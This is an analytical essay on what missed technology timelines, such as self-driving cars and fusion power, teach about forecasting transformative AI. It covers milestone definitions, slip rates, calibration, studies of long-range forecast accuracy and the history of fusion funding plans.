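# What missed technology timelines show about forecasting transformative AI

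## What a technology timeline predicts and how it is scored

A technology timeline forecast gives a date or range of dates when a technology will reach a specified point, or the probability that it will do so by a given date. Governments use these forecasts to plan power grids and write laws, and companies use them to decide what to build. Researchers have been making them about artificial intelligence since the 1950s. Fusion power and self-driving cars have repeatedly missed their forecast dates, while solar power and gene sequencing advanced faster than most forecasters expected.

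People who want to know when AI will change the world draw two opposite lessons from that record.

Some people argue that predicted dates for AI have been missed for seventy years, so today's predictions should be discounted. Muehlhauser (2016), an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed the field's early forecasts to test this view. Some were badly wrong. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

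Experts have also often dismissed technologies that then arrived quickly, so today's dates may be too late. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, and in 1903 they flew. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off.

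Both arguments start from real cases, but one supports an earlier date and the other a later one. Weighing them requires defining some terms first, because much of the disagreement over who was right is about what people had forecast.

### Milestone, horizon and confidence

A checkable forecast needs a milestone (the event that settles it), a horizon (the time from the forecast to its target date), and a stated confidence, such as "70% likely".

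The milestone causes most of the trouble. Suppose an engineer says in 2025 that robots will repair roofs by 2035, and that the invented history of roof-repairing robots then runs like this:

| Kind of milestone | What happens | Year | "By 2035" was |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | A robot mends one roof at a test site | 2031 | right |
| First paid service | A homeowner pays for a robot repair | 2034 | right |
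| Wide use | Robots do half of one country's roof repairs | 2048 | 13 years early |
| Economic effect | Roofing costs fall visibly in national statistics | 2054 | 19 years early |

The engineer can honestly call the prediction a success while a critic honestly calls it a blunder, because "Robots will repair roofs" fits all four rows.

AI forecasts currently have this problem. Over a year and a half, progress on mathematics and coding benchmarks ran far ahead of most of the forecasts that Todd scored, but most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a similar complaint about two more closely related milestones. In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that AI progress at the developer Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the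 research. Tadepalli accepts this as evidence about automating AI research, but the estimate has no bearing on whether automated research then leads quickly to systems that match top experts at almost every cognitive task.

Some forecasts have no usable milestone. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that the prediction has no definition, so there is nothing to score it against a year later. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes the same problem with a forecast of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, where readers have to work out what would count as an Omega point and, more importantly, what wouldn't.

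By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The milestone counts as reached when more than half of the paper's panel of AI experts agrees that it has been. The median expert gave it an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median expert's forecast has a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 75% chance that it comes before 2065.

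The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the probabilities based on that assumption by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These results are rough because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers. These experts therefore give AGI even odds only by some year after 2050, though 2050 is the date people repeat.

A date given alone can also be ambiguous because it may be the single most likely year or the median. The most likely year is usually earlier than the median when an event has a long tail of possible late dates. As Todd notes, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress published in 2025, describes the path its writers thought most likely. Their median dates were later, so scoring the scenario as a median forecast judges it too harshly.

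### Slippage and the slip rate

Slippage is the repeated moving of a predicted date to a later one. The slip rate is the number of years the predicted date moved divided by the number of calendar years that passed. Suppose four project teams each say in 2030 that their machine will be on sale in 2040, and someone asks them again in 2036.

| Invented project | New date, given in 2036 | Slip rate | Wait remaining |
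|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge-inspecting drone | 2040 | 0 | 4 years |
| Cargo airship | 2043 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 | 7 years |
| Roof-repairing robot | 2046 | 6 ÷ 6 = 1 | 10 years |
| Seabed-mining crawler | 2049 | 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5 | 13 years |

The drone team is on schedule. The airship team is approaching its goal at half the planned speed. The robot team is exactly as far from its goal as it was six years earlier, and the crawler team is farther away than it was then.

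If the slip rate *s* stays constant and the original horizon is *H* years, the wait remaining after *t* years is *H* − (1 − *s*)*t*. This reaches zero when *t* = *H* / (1 − *s*). The airship, with *H* = 10 and *s* = 0.5, arrives after 20 years, in 2050. If *s* were 1, the remaining wait would stay at *H* years and the airship would never arrive.

The quantity 1 − *s* is the speed of real progress as a fraction of the speed the forecaster keeps assuming. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario by this pace instead of by hits and misses. They found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's speed, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At the 65% pace, their dates would have slipped by 0.35 of a year every year if they had kept assuming the original speed. They instead applied the slower pace to the rest of the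 scenario, which moved its jump from automated coding to superintelligence, originally set in 2027, to between late 2027 and mid-2029. If the new pace is right, the date will not need to move again.

Forecast dates can also move earlier. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought it likely to arrive during 2027. The date had moved at least a year earlier in three months, a slip rate of −4 or lower. That figure mostly reflects how volatile the measure is over short periods.

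Real slip rates are rarely as clean as those in the invented examples. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosive development in science by 1978. In 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. Between these two forecasts, both from Muehlhauser's collection, the date slipped 16 years in 8, a rate of 2, but the rate is approximate because the wording of the milestone also changed. In 1959 Good had made a guess centred on 1979 for a "really useful artificial brain", so his date hardly moved between 1959 and 1962.

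Predictions from different people can appear to slip as a group even if nobody revises a date. *How We're Predicting AI*, an analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions, found support for the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Treated as a single series, those predictions appear to have a slip rate near 1, but they come from many different people. Perhaps people tend to find predictions about twenty years out worth publishing.

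A date that keeps moving later is stronger evidence against a forecaster than a single wrong date. Wilbur Wright's fifty-year estimate was one error, and anyone who gives 80% confidence should be wrong one time in five. A forecaster whose date moves later at every revision has repeated an error in the same direction, despite having a chance to learn each time. But a date can also keep moving without the forecaster being inconsistent. Someone who thinks a breakthrough has a steady 5% chance each year will always put the date by which it has an even chance of happening about fourteen years ahead.

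### Targets, promises and plans

Many of the dates that critics count as failed forecasts were targets, sales promises or conditional plans rather than forecasts. A manager may set a target that the team will probably miss, because a tight deadline keeps people working quickly. Several of the best-known dates for self-driving cars were sales promises to customers and investors. A conditional plan gives a date that assumes something else happens first. Some of the early dates for fusion power, for example, assumed a level of funding that never came.

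Armstrong and colleagues count plans and scenarios as conditional predictions, which need different scoring. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, contrasts an ordinary question, "Will the Democrats win the next election?", with a conditional one, "If they win, how does that change the chance of a stock market crash?" If they lose, the answer to the second question is neither right nor wrong. The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is also conditional, since it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments forced a slowdown, a miss would be weak evidence about the forecasters' judgement.

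Promises are still useful evidence if their bias is steady and someone has measured it. Todd found that the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic, and that a listener would have done well to assume that what they expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

### Calibration and the choice of comparison

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often the forecasts come true. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Measuring calibration takes many settled forecasts, because nobody can judge a probability from one outcome.

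Scoring predictions also requires an honest grader. The *State of AI Report* grades its own past predictions, which few forecasters do, and by Lee's account it requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. Of last year's ten predictions, it found two right, five partly right and three wrong. The hit rate is 20% or 70%, depending on whether partial successes count. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own scoring of them was very inaccurate.

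Forecasters usually check a forecast that has not yet come due against a reference class, the set of past cases whose outcomes are used to estimate a new one. They call this the outside view. In the inside view, the roof engineer lists the steps that remain (a better gripper, a safety certificate, a sales network), estimates how long each will take, and adds them up to ten years. In the outside view, the engineer asks how long earlier building machines took to get from a similar stage to market. The inside view tends to give the shorter estimate. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late.

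Armstrong and colleagues cite evidence that the outside view improves accuracy in at least some fields, but they warn that people who use it rarely justify grouping their examples together. The warning applies to both arguments about AI's dates, since each takes an outside view. Comparing today's forecasts of transformative AI with the AI forecasts of the 1960s suggests a later date than predicted, while comparing transformative AI with powered flight suggests an earlier one. So far neither side has given much of a reason for its choice of comparison.

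### Human-level scores, general intelligence and transformative AI

Forecasts about advanced AI use three milestones that people often run together.

The narrowest is human-level performance on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that machines have been superhuman at narrow jobs such as complex calculation for decades, without anyone calling them generally intelligent. Testing a wider range of tasks helps only partly because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues, whoever makes the claim usually picks the tasks, and a result is only as general as the tasks tested. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that he gave no definition or test. Scores also depend on the test set-up.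 On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) disagree on how broad and how strong a system's abilities must be. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and on its scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) split cognition into ten faculties and propose comparing a system on each with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. They consider existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition. Musser writes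 in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others it is still missing essential parts. Unless a forecast defines AGI, its predicted date could therefore be early, late or already past.

Transformative AI is a claim about consequences. It means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The term comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, who also gave a more detailed version that any one of three things would satisfy:

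- AI that can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that can do the tasks making up most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or more than half of its wages, at a cost similar to people's.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself.

Transformative AI need not be generally intelligent. Karnofsky's examples include a system that reads papers, forms hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up all of science, but lacks many ordinary human abilities. A generally intelligent system might also not be transformative, at least for some years, if it costs too much or people are slow to adopt it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found that writers use the term for changes ranging from the scale of electricity to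 that of the industrial revolution.

Karnofsky's two versions can also give different dates. The short one requires a transition, while the first two items on the list require only that AI be capable of certain work. In the invented example of roof robots, 23 years passed between demonstration and economic effect. Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky worked, put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. It later explained that it saw a decent chance that developments in AI would more or less lock in the full impact within a few decades, though that impact might not be visible by then. It compared this to the industrial revolution, whose effects may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, before most of them had happened. On that reading, a forecast of transformative AI by 2036 could be correct even if most of the effects had not appeared by that year.

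## How often long-range technology forecasts have come true

Simon's chess prediction and Wilbur Wright's fifty years are famous because they were so wrong, so they don't show how often forecasts fail. Measuring that requires grading every prediction on a list of old ones, including the dull ones. Only a few studies have done this. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) graded a hundred forecasts from a well-known 1967 book. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used about 300 that analysts had checked for the US Department of Defense. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked 435 more for Open Philanthropy, all with horizons of ten years or longer. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) graded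 81 predictions from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020.

| Study | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | Judges on average called it at least a good prediction that had come true by 2000 | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | The event happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | The same rule | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | A working, tested system existed somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

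The rates run from 14% to 76%, and much of that spread probably comes from the middle column.

### A hundred "very likely" innovations

Albright's hundred forecasts come from *The Year 2000*, by Anthony Wiener and Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who became the leading futurist of his day. They called all hundred innovations very likely by the end of the century. Eight judges with industrial and academic backgrounds rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", and a 5 meant roughly "what were they thinking?" Cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers ranked near the top, while human hibernation and excavation by nuclear explosives ranked at the bottom.

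To pass, a forecast needed an average mark of 2 or better. This was strict, since a forecast failed with an average of 2.125 if seven judges gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3. Still, the rule does not seem to have changed the total much. Hines, a professional futurist who went through the same list alone, found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and that another 25% were close.

Kahn and Wiener expected to do far better. They wrote that a responsible opinion could be found behind each forecast and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, suggests this could mean either that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred forecasts to come true, or that they thought 90 to 95 of them had a "great likelihood", which might mean anything from 65% to 90%. Even on the second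 reading, they should have expected about 60 or more to come true.

Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because Kahn and Wiener go on to list 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they give even odds, give or take a factor of five, or a probability between 17% and 83%. That would imply they gave each of the first hundred a probability above 83%. If so, the two futurists were worse calibrated than untrained people answering general-knowledge questions, who tend to be right 70 to 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

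Accuracy varied widely between fields. Albright's paper splits the forecasts into nine groups. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while no other group exceeded 50%. Albright suggests this is because computing's falling costs and rising capabilities were already visible in 1967, so forecasters could extrapolate these trends.

Forecasts from before the computer age did about as well as the book as a whole. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from that period with what followed and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Technical expertise barely helped. Predictions about a technology's effects did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself, which is a reason for caution in forecasting transformative AI, since it is defined by its effects.

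### When the date has to be right

Unlike Albright, both Mullins and Fye et al. counted a forecast as correct only if the event came within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 therefore succeeded only if the event came between 1997 and 2003. A technology that arrived in 1994 counted as a failure, just like one that never arrived. Mullins also graded 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000* under this rule, and 12 passed.

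The two studies disagree about long horizons. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell with distance. Mullins found no fall, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The scoring rule may hide some of the decline, because it allows an error of three years either way on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one. But that cannot explain why forecasts 11 to 20 years out did so much better in one sample than in the other. Mullins also included forecasts about population and the economy, but this cannot explain the gap either, because the technology forecasts alone succeeded 37% of the time. The two teams most likely got different results because they drew on different documents.

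Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and that numerical methods are best at predicting when, but in Mullins's data the experts did badly at both. Only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts in the final analysis had come true at any date, compared with 52 of the 78 forecasts that extended a numerical trend. However, almost all of the expert forecasts came from a single study that the think tank RAND published in 1964, so the gap may be due more to that study than to experts in general.

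Kott and Perconti asked an easier question. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each predicted technology had become a complete system that had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in experimental use. A forecast received full credit if the technology reached that stage in any country by 2020, even if it was not widely used or arrived twenty years earlier than predicted. Kott and Perconti were stricter in one respect, because they rewrote forecasts that something was possible if research went well as flat statements that it would exist.

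A study of military technology forecasts from the 1990s contrasts its 76% accuracy rate with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found at long horizons, and takes the higher figure as evidence that long-range forecasting works. This evidence is weak because the two figures measure different things. The military forecasters had a good idea of what engineers would be able to build within a generation, but the study does not test whether they knew when engineers would be able to build it.

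The difference between fields remains when the test changes. Forecasts about sensing, command and electronic warfare averaged 87%, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 65%. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than the rest, but could not explain why from their data. Three studies with different samples, two of which defined success quite differently, have therefore found computing easier to forecast. People may simply have made safer predictions about it.

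### Early and late errors

Both Fye and colleagues and Mullins report that forecasters had no general bias toward optimism, and that events came early about as often as they came late. These findings don't support moving every forecast date back.

But Mullins could only measure the size of an error when the event had happened, which was true of 236 of the 423 forecasts in the final analysis. The other 187 had no arrival date and dropped out of the comparison, although many were for things expected by 2000 that still did not exist in 2018. Some of the 187 were not late in any useful sense, such as forecasts that an existing state of affairs would continue. But if half of them were overdue, and the 236 split evenly between early and late, late events would outnumber early ones by about 1.8 to one. Mullins had also removed twelve forecasts as outliers because they missed by more than 23 years,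 apparently all on the late side.

Two-thirds of the events the RAND experts predicted had not happened. The 19 that did happen came, on average, six years earlier than predicted, so looking only at those would make the experts seem too cautious.

Overall, some technologies arrived earlier than forecast, others arrived later, and a large share did not arrive. Neither study supports shifting every forecast date by a fixed amount.

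### Did the futurists do "fine"?

Karnofsky (2022) wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* to answer people who dismiss all talk of the distant future, including forecasts of advanced AI, because they think past futurists were hopeless. He commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to collect predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Because these three are famous for their stories, critics could not say he had picked them for being right.

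Among predictions looking at least thirty years ahead, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who said in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents on their telephone screens. He thought Clarke was solid and Heinlein was bad. He argues that they were mediocre overall, but that getting nearly half of unobvious predictions right is good enough for such forecasts to deserve attention.

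Spicer acknowledges in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* that the scoring is open to dispute, and a stricter grader could judge the same predictions much more harshly. The treatment of near misses matters most. Karnofsky's percentages leave out every prediction that Arb marked as ambiguous or nearly right, and counting those as wrong lowers Asimov to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%. Most of the predictions also had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones. A grader who insists on predictions as written would exclude these, but that would not make the writers' record much worse. Of the few predictions that were difficult, purely technological and firmly dated, 11 were right, 7 were wrong and 7 were unclear.

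A forecaster who mixes safe predictions with wild ones can have a respectable average even if all the wild ones are wrong. Several of Heinlein's correct predictions were easy ones, such as that time travel would not be invented. On the predictions that Arb rated as difficult, he had one success and 16 failures.

Different graders can score the same prediction differently even when they use the same scale. Spicer had OpenAI's language models extract and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles by Arb's rules. The models' scores matched Arb's on seven of the ten predictions that both had found, and were generally harsher.

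Assessments of Ray Kurzweil's accuracy vary widely. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) into 172 predictions about 2009 and had volunteers mark them. In one group, 42% of the marks were "true" or "weakly true", and in a second group 30% were. Kurzweil himself counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct. The score depends partly on how the text is divided into predictions. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. The scorers treated this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gave the passage a score of 50% even though its only interesting claim was wrong.

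Those percentages are also shares of all the marks given, and the volunteers did not all grade the same predictions, so 42% is not necessarily the share of predictions that came true. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 in the same book did worse. Karnofsky reports that 52% of the marks were plainly "false", and that marks on the false side outnumbered those on the true side by almost three to one.

Karnofsky is right that forecasts can be overconfident and still useful. Kahn and Wiener were far too sure of themselves, but their list would have been worth reading in 1967. Calling a track record "fine" requires a comparison, though, and nobody knows how a well-read person with no special forecasting skill would have scored on the same questions. Karnofsky acknowledges this and instead judges how hard each prediction looks. He also expects today's AI forecasters to do better because they work harder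 at it, which is plausible, but none of these studies tests it.

### Why the hit rates teach so little

Muehlhauser looked for better evidence and mostly gave up. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), he explains that all the large studies he found, including the one his organisation paid Mullins to carry out, share the same weaknesses.

Vague wording is the most obvious problem in judging whether a forecast came true. One of the RAND forecasts was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet made this true, but in a later decade if "wide access" means millions or billions of people than if it means thousands.

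Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and without that we can't tell from a hit rate whether they were well calibrated. *The Year 2000* is unusual in giving even a rough figure for its confidence, which is why we can justifiably call it overconfident.

The success rates also lack a baseline, and a forecaster can score 100% by predicting only near-certainties, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. A poll of educated people, taken at the time, on the same questions could have provided a baseline, as could a simple extension of the existing trend. Mullins instead calculated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, assuming that an event could fall anywhere in a 59-year span. Muehlhauser finds this unconvincing, and Mullins also misused the figure. The statistical test could show only that a method was worse than guessing, but when no method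 failed it, Mullins concluded that all of them beat a guess, including expert opinion, which had scored 17%.

Finally, the forecasters had little reason to care about accuracy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the people who made the best-known long-range forecasts nor those who paid for them ever checked whether the forecasts came true. A forecast that nobody plans to score may be meant to start a discussion or sell a book. The old hit rates therefore cannot settle whether present-day forecasters who publish probabilities and expect to be graded will do better or worse.

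### Which forecasts people remember

Muehlhauser also noticed that most arguments about long-range forecasting are lists of anecdotes, with believers citing forecasts that look prescient and skeptics citing embarrassing failures. Both kinds are easy to find because people repeat the extreme cases rather than, say, a forecast that was off by four years.

Collecting every forecast does not fully solve this, because people stop forecasting a technology once it arrives. Suppose that every year from 1950, someone predicts that each of two machines is ten years away. The first machine arrives in 1960, as originally predicted, after ten predictions. The second has still not arrived by 2020, by which time sixty predictions have come due and failed. A researcher who pools all seventy will report that 86% of predicted dates passed without the machine appearing, even though one of the two technologies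 arrived exactly when first predicted. Counting by technology instead of by forecast gives a failure rate of 50%. The same problem affects any collection of AI predictions, since people keep predicting new dates for a goal that stays out of reach for seventy years.

Kott and Perconti point out that their study, like most in the field, ignores technologies that nobody forecast. A list of predictions can show which expected technologies failed to arrive, but not which ones arrived unexpectedly. Many forecasts also drop out because nobody can establish what happened. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a larger follow-up to the Defense Department work, in which analysts found 2,092 forecasts precise enough to assess but could verify only 1,055. If it is easier to document something that happened than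 something that did not, the published success rates are too high.

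## Dates that depend on funding: fusion power

Fusion power has the best-known record of missed dates, though some of those dates depended on funding that was never provided. In 1968, according to Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*, David Rose of MIT thought that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, or by 2003 at the latest. By September 2026, no fusion experiment had produced more electricity than its facility consumed, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth* (2026).

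Fusion researchers often blame the field's missed dates on a lack of money. Paz-Soldan writes in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that for much of its history fusion had "sub-critical" funding, too little to solve all the problems of building a power plant. The other explanation is that researchers underestimated those problems. If money was the only obstacle, we can learn little about the researchers' technical judgement from the missed dates.

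### What a fusion plant has to do

Fusion releases energy by merging light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. The easiest fuel is a mixture of two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, heated to about 100 million degrees. At that temperature the atoms separate into a plasma, a gas of free nuclei and electrons, which cools if it touches the walls of its chamber. Most large experiments hold the plasma away from the walls with magnetic fields, usually in a ring-shaped chamber called a tokamak. The US National Ignition Facility (NIF) instead uses lasers to compress a fuel pellet so that it fuses before it can fly apart.

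The plasma must be hot enough for colliding nuclei to fuse, dense enough for them to collide often, and well enough insulated to keep its heat. Physicists measure the insulation by the confinement time, which is roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if the heating stopped. At a given temperature, doubling the density quadruples the number of collisions but only doubles the heat the plasma has to lose. Whether fusion can make up for the lost heat therefore depends on the density multiplied by the confinement time. The Lawson criterion sets a minimum for this product. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain as measured against the Lawson criterion* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) uses it to compare decades of experiments.

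The gain, *Q*, is the fusion power divided by the heating power put into the plasma. Breakeven is *Q* = 1. About a fifth of the energy from fusing deuterium and tritium stays in the plasma and helps heat it, while neutrons carry off the rest. At *Q* = 5, the plasma therefore heats itself as much as the outside heaters do.

A fusion plasma can reach breakeven in a facility that still uses far more electricity than it could generate. The Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), by the plasma physicist John Holdren, gives the example of the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England. In late 2023, JET averaged 11.6 megawatts of fusion power for six seconds from 35 megawatts of heating, a *Q* of about 0.33. But the whole system drew about 500 megawatts of electricity, and a power plant could have turned the fusion output into only about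 7 megawatts. The facility was therefore a factor of seventy short of breakeven, compared with a factor of three for the plasma. The factor of seventy exaggerates the remaining gap, because JET had copper magnets and newer machines with superconducting magnets should waste much less electricity.

A fusion power plant has to run for months rather than seconds, withstand constant neutron bombardment and make its own tritium, which barely exists in nature. A forecast about "fusion" could refer to breakeven, to net electricity or to a plant that sells power at a profit, and those milestones might be decades apart.

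### Five budgets and five dates

The clearest conditional forecast in the field's history is the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). The planners knew that others would set their funding, so they drew up five budgets, called Logics, and estimated when each would lead to a demonstration reactor, a prototype from which industry could develop commercial plants.

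| Budget | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I. Steady research | no date | no total |
| II. Moderate growth | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive (the reference case) | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | about 1990 | $20.1 billion |

On the lowest budget, the planners warned, a practical fusion power system "might never be built".

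The slower programme, Logic II, would have cost more in total than Logic III, mainly because it included seven more years of laboratory operations. But a faster programme needs more money each year. In the reference case, annual spending would rise from $159 million in 1976 to $648 million in 1981 and peak at just over $1 billion in 1995.

That money would have paid for a series of tokamaks. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton would start in mid-1981, an ignition test reactor would follow in 1985, and an experimental reactor would produce net electricity in the early 1990s, before the demonstration reactor in 1998. The planners estimated that, on the reference budget, good physics results would bring the demonstration reactor forward to 1995 and disappointing ones would delay it to 2005. If the results were really poor, the programme would stop to reassess, without setting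 a new date. Short of that, they thought funding could affect the date more than the roughly ten years they allowed for physics, because the demonstration reactor could come as early as 1990 or never, depending on the budget.

Using the 1998 date to forecast when fusion would arrive also required a forecast of the budget. Suppose a reader in 1976 thought the reference budget had a 30% chance of being funded, and that a reactor had a 50% chance of running by 1998 with that budget and no chance without it. The reader's probability of a reactor by 1998 would then be 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. Physicists are the right people to estimate the chance of success with the budget, but they have no special knowledge of whether it will be funded. They are also asking for the money, which gives them a reason to be optimistic about what it will achieve.

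### What the programme received

Congress never provided the reference budget. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Magnetic Fusion Program Plan* (1985) dropped the goal of a working reactor by 2000 and set no new date. Its preface explains that the country no longer felt the same urgency about energy, but also says that some of the problems had proved harder than expected.

*A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (Baldwin, Brolin and colleagues, 1990) states that the 1976 plan "was not funded". Spending had fallen to less than half its 1977 level, although even Logic II required it to grow. The programme was therefore following something like Logic I, for which the planners had made no promises.

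Baldwin and colleagues set 2020 as the date for a demonstration reactor, provided that annual spending rose to about $600 million by the mid-1990s. If both plans' dates are treated as unconditional predictions, the date slipped 22 years in 14, or about 1.6 years per year. But the second plan's funding did not materialise either. The United States never built the burning-plasma experiment that was meant to come next, and Paz-Soldan describes two decades of stagnation after budgets collapsed in the late 1980s.

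### Money or difficulty?

The budget history is enough to explain why no demonstration reactor ran in 1998. It doesn't show whether one would have run if Congress had paid for it, because the date would also have been missed if fusion was harder than planners expected. The two explanations predict different results for the machines that were funded. If money was all that fusion lacked, those machines should have opened roughly on time and worked about as well as their designers expected.

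More funding clearly led to progress. US funding rose sharply from 1974, and according to Baldwin and colleagues, the power gain in the best experiments then grew more than 10,000-fold in 15 years. By 1990 JET had reached an equivalent *Q* of about 0.8, which is the gain its deuterium plasma would have had with tritium added. JET reached about 0.67 with actual tritium in 1997, though for a much shorter burst than in 2023, and no magnetic machine has beaten that ratio since. Progress on this measure stopped when governments stopped finishing larger machines, as we would expect if it depended on funding.

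But the funded machines had trouble too. TFTR made its first plasma in December 1982, about 18 months late, a modest delay for a machine of its kind. But it was supposed to reach breakeven, and it closed in 1997 without doing so. NIF is a stronger case, because lack of money does not explain its delay. Its laser was ready in 2009, and its managers aimed for ignition by 2012. The laser worked, but the pellets produced far less energy than the simulations had predicted. It took until December 2022, ten years past the target, for a pellet to produce more energy than the laser had delivered.

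Researchers had misjudged the physics of fusion well before the 1976 budget could have delayed it. Baldwin and colleagues recall that the optimism of the 1950s gave way to serious doubt in the early 1960s, because heat escaped from the plasma in many more ways than researchers had expected.

Costs also rose faster than inflation. In 1976, planners estimated that a demonstration reactor would cost $1.2 billion to build. The estimate in the 1990 plan was $4 billion, although prices in general had only about doubled. The 1990 plan also gave a capital cost of $4.9 billion for ITER, an international test reactor then being designed. The partners later switched to a smaller design to halve the cost, but it still rose by more than inflation explains. By October 2025, the European Court of Auditors put the EU's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, as Feore (2026) reports in *Brussels bets on fusion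 power*.

These costs make the two explanations hard to separate, because people who underestimate how hard a machine is to build will also underestimate its price. They can then receive all the funding they asked for and still not have enough.

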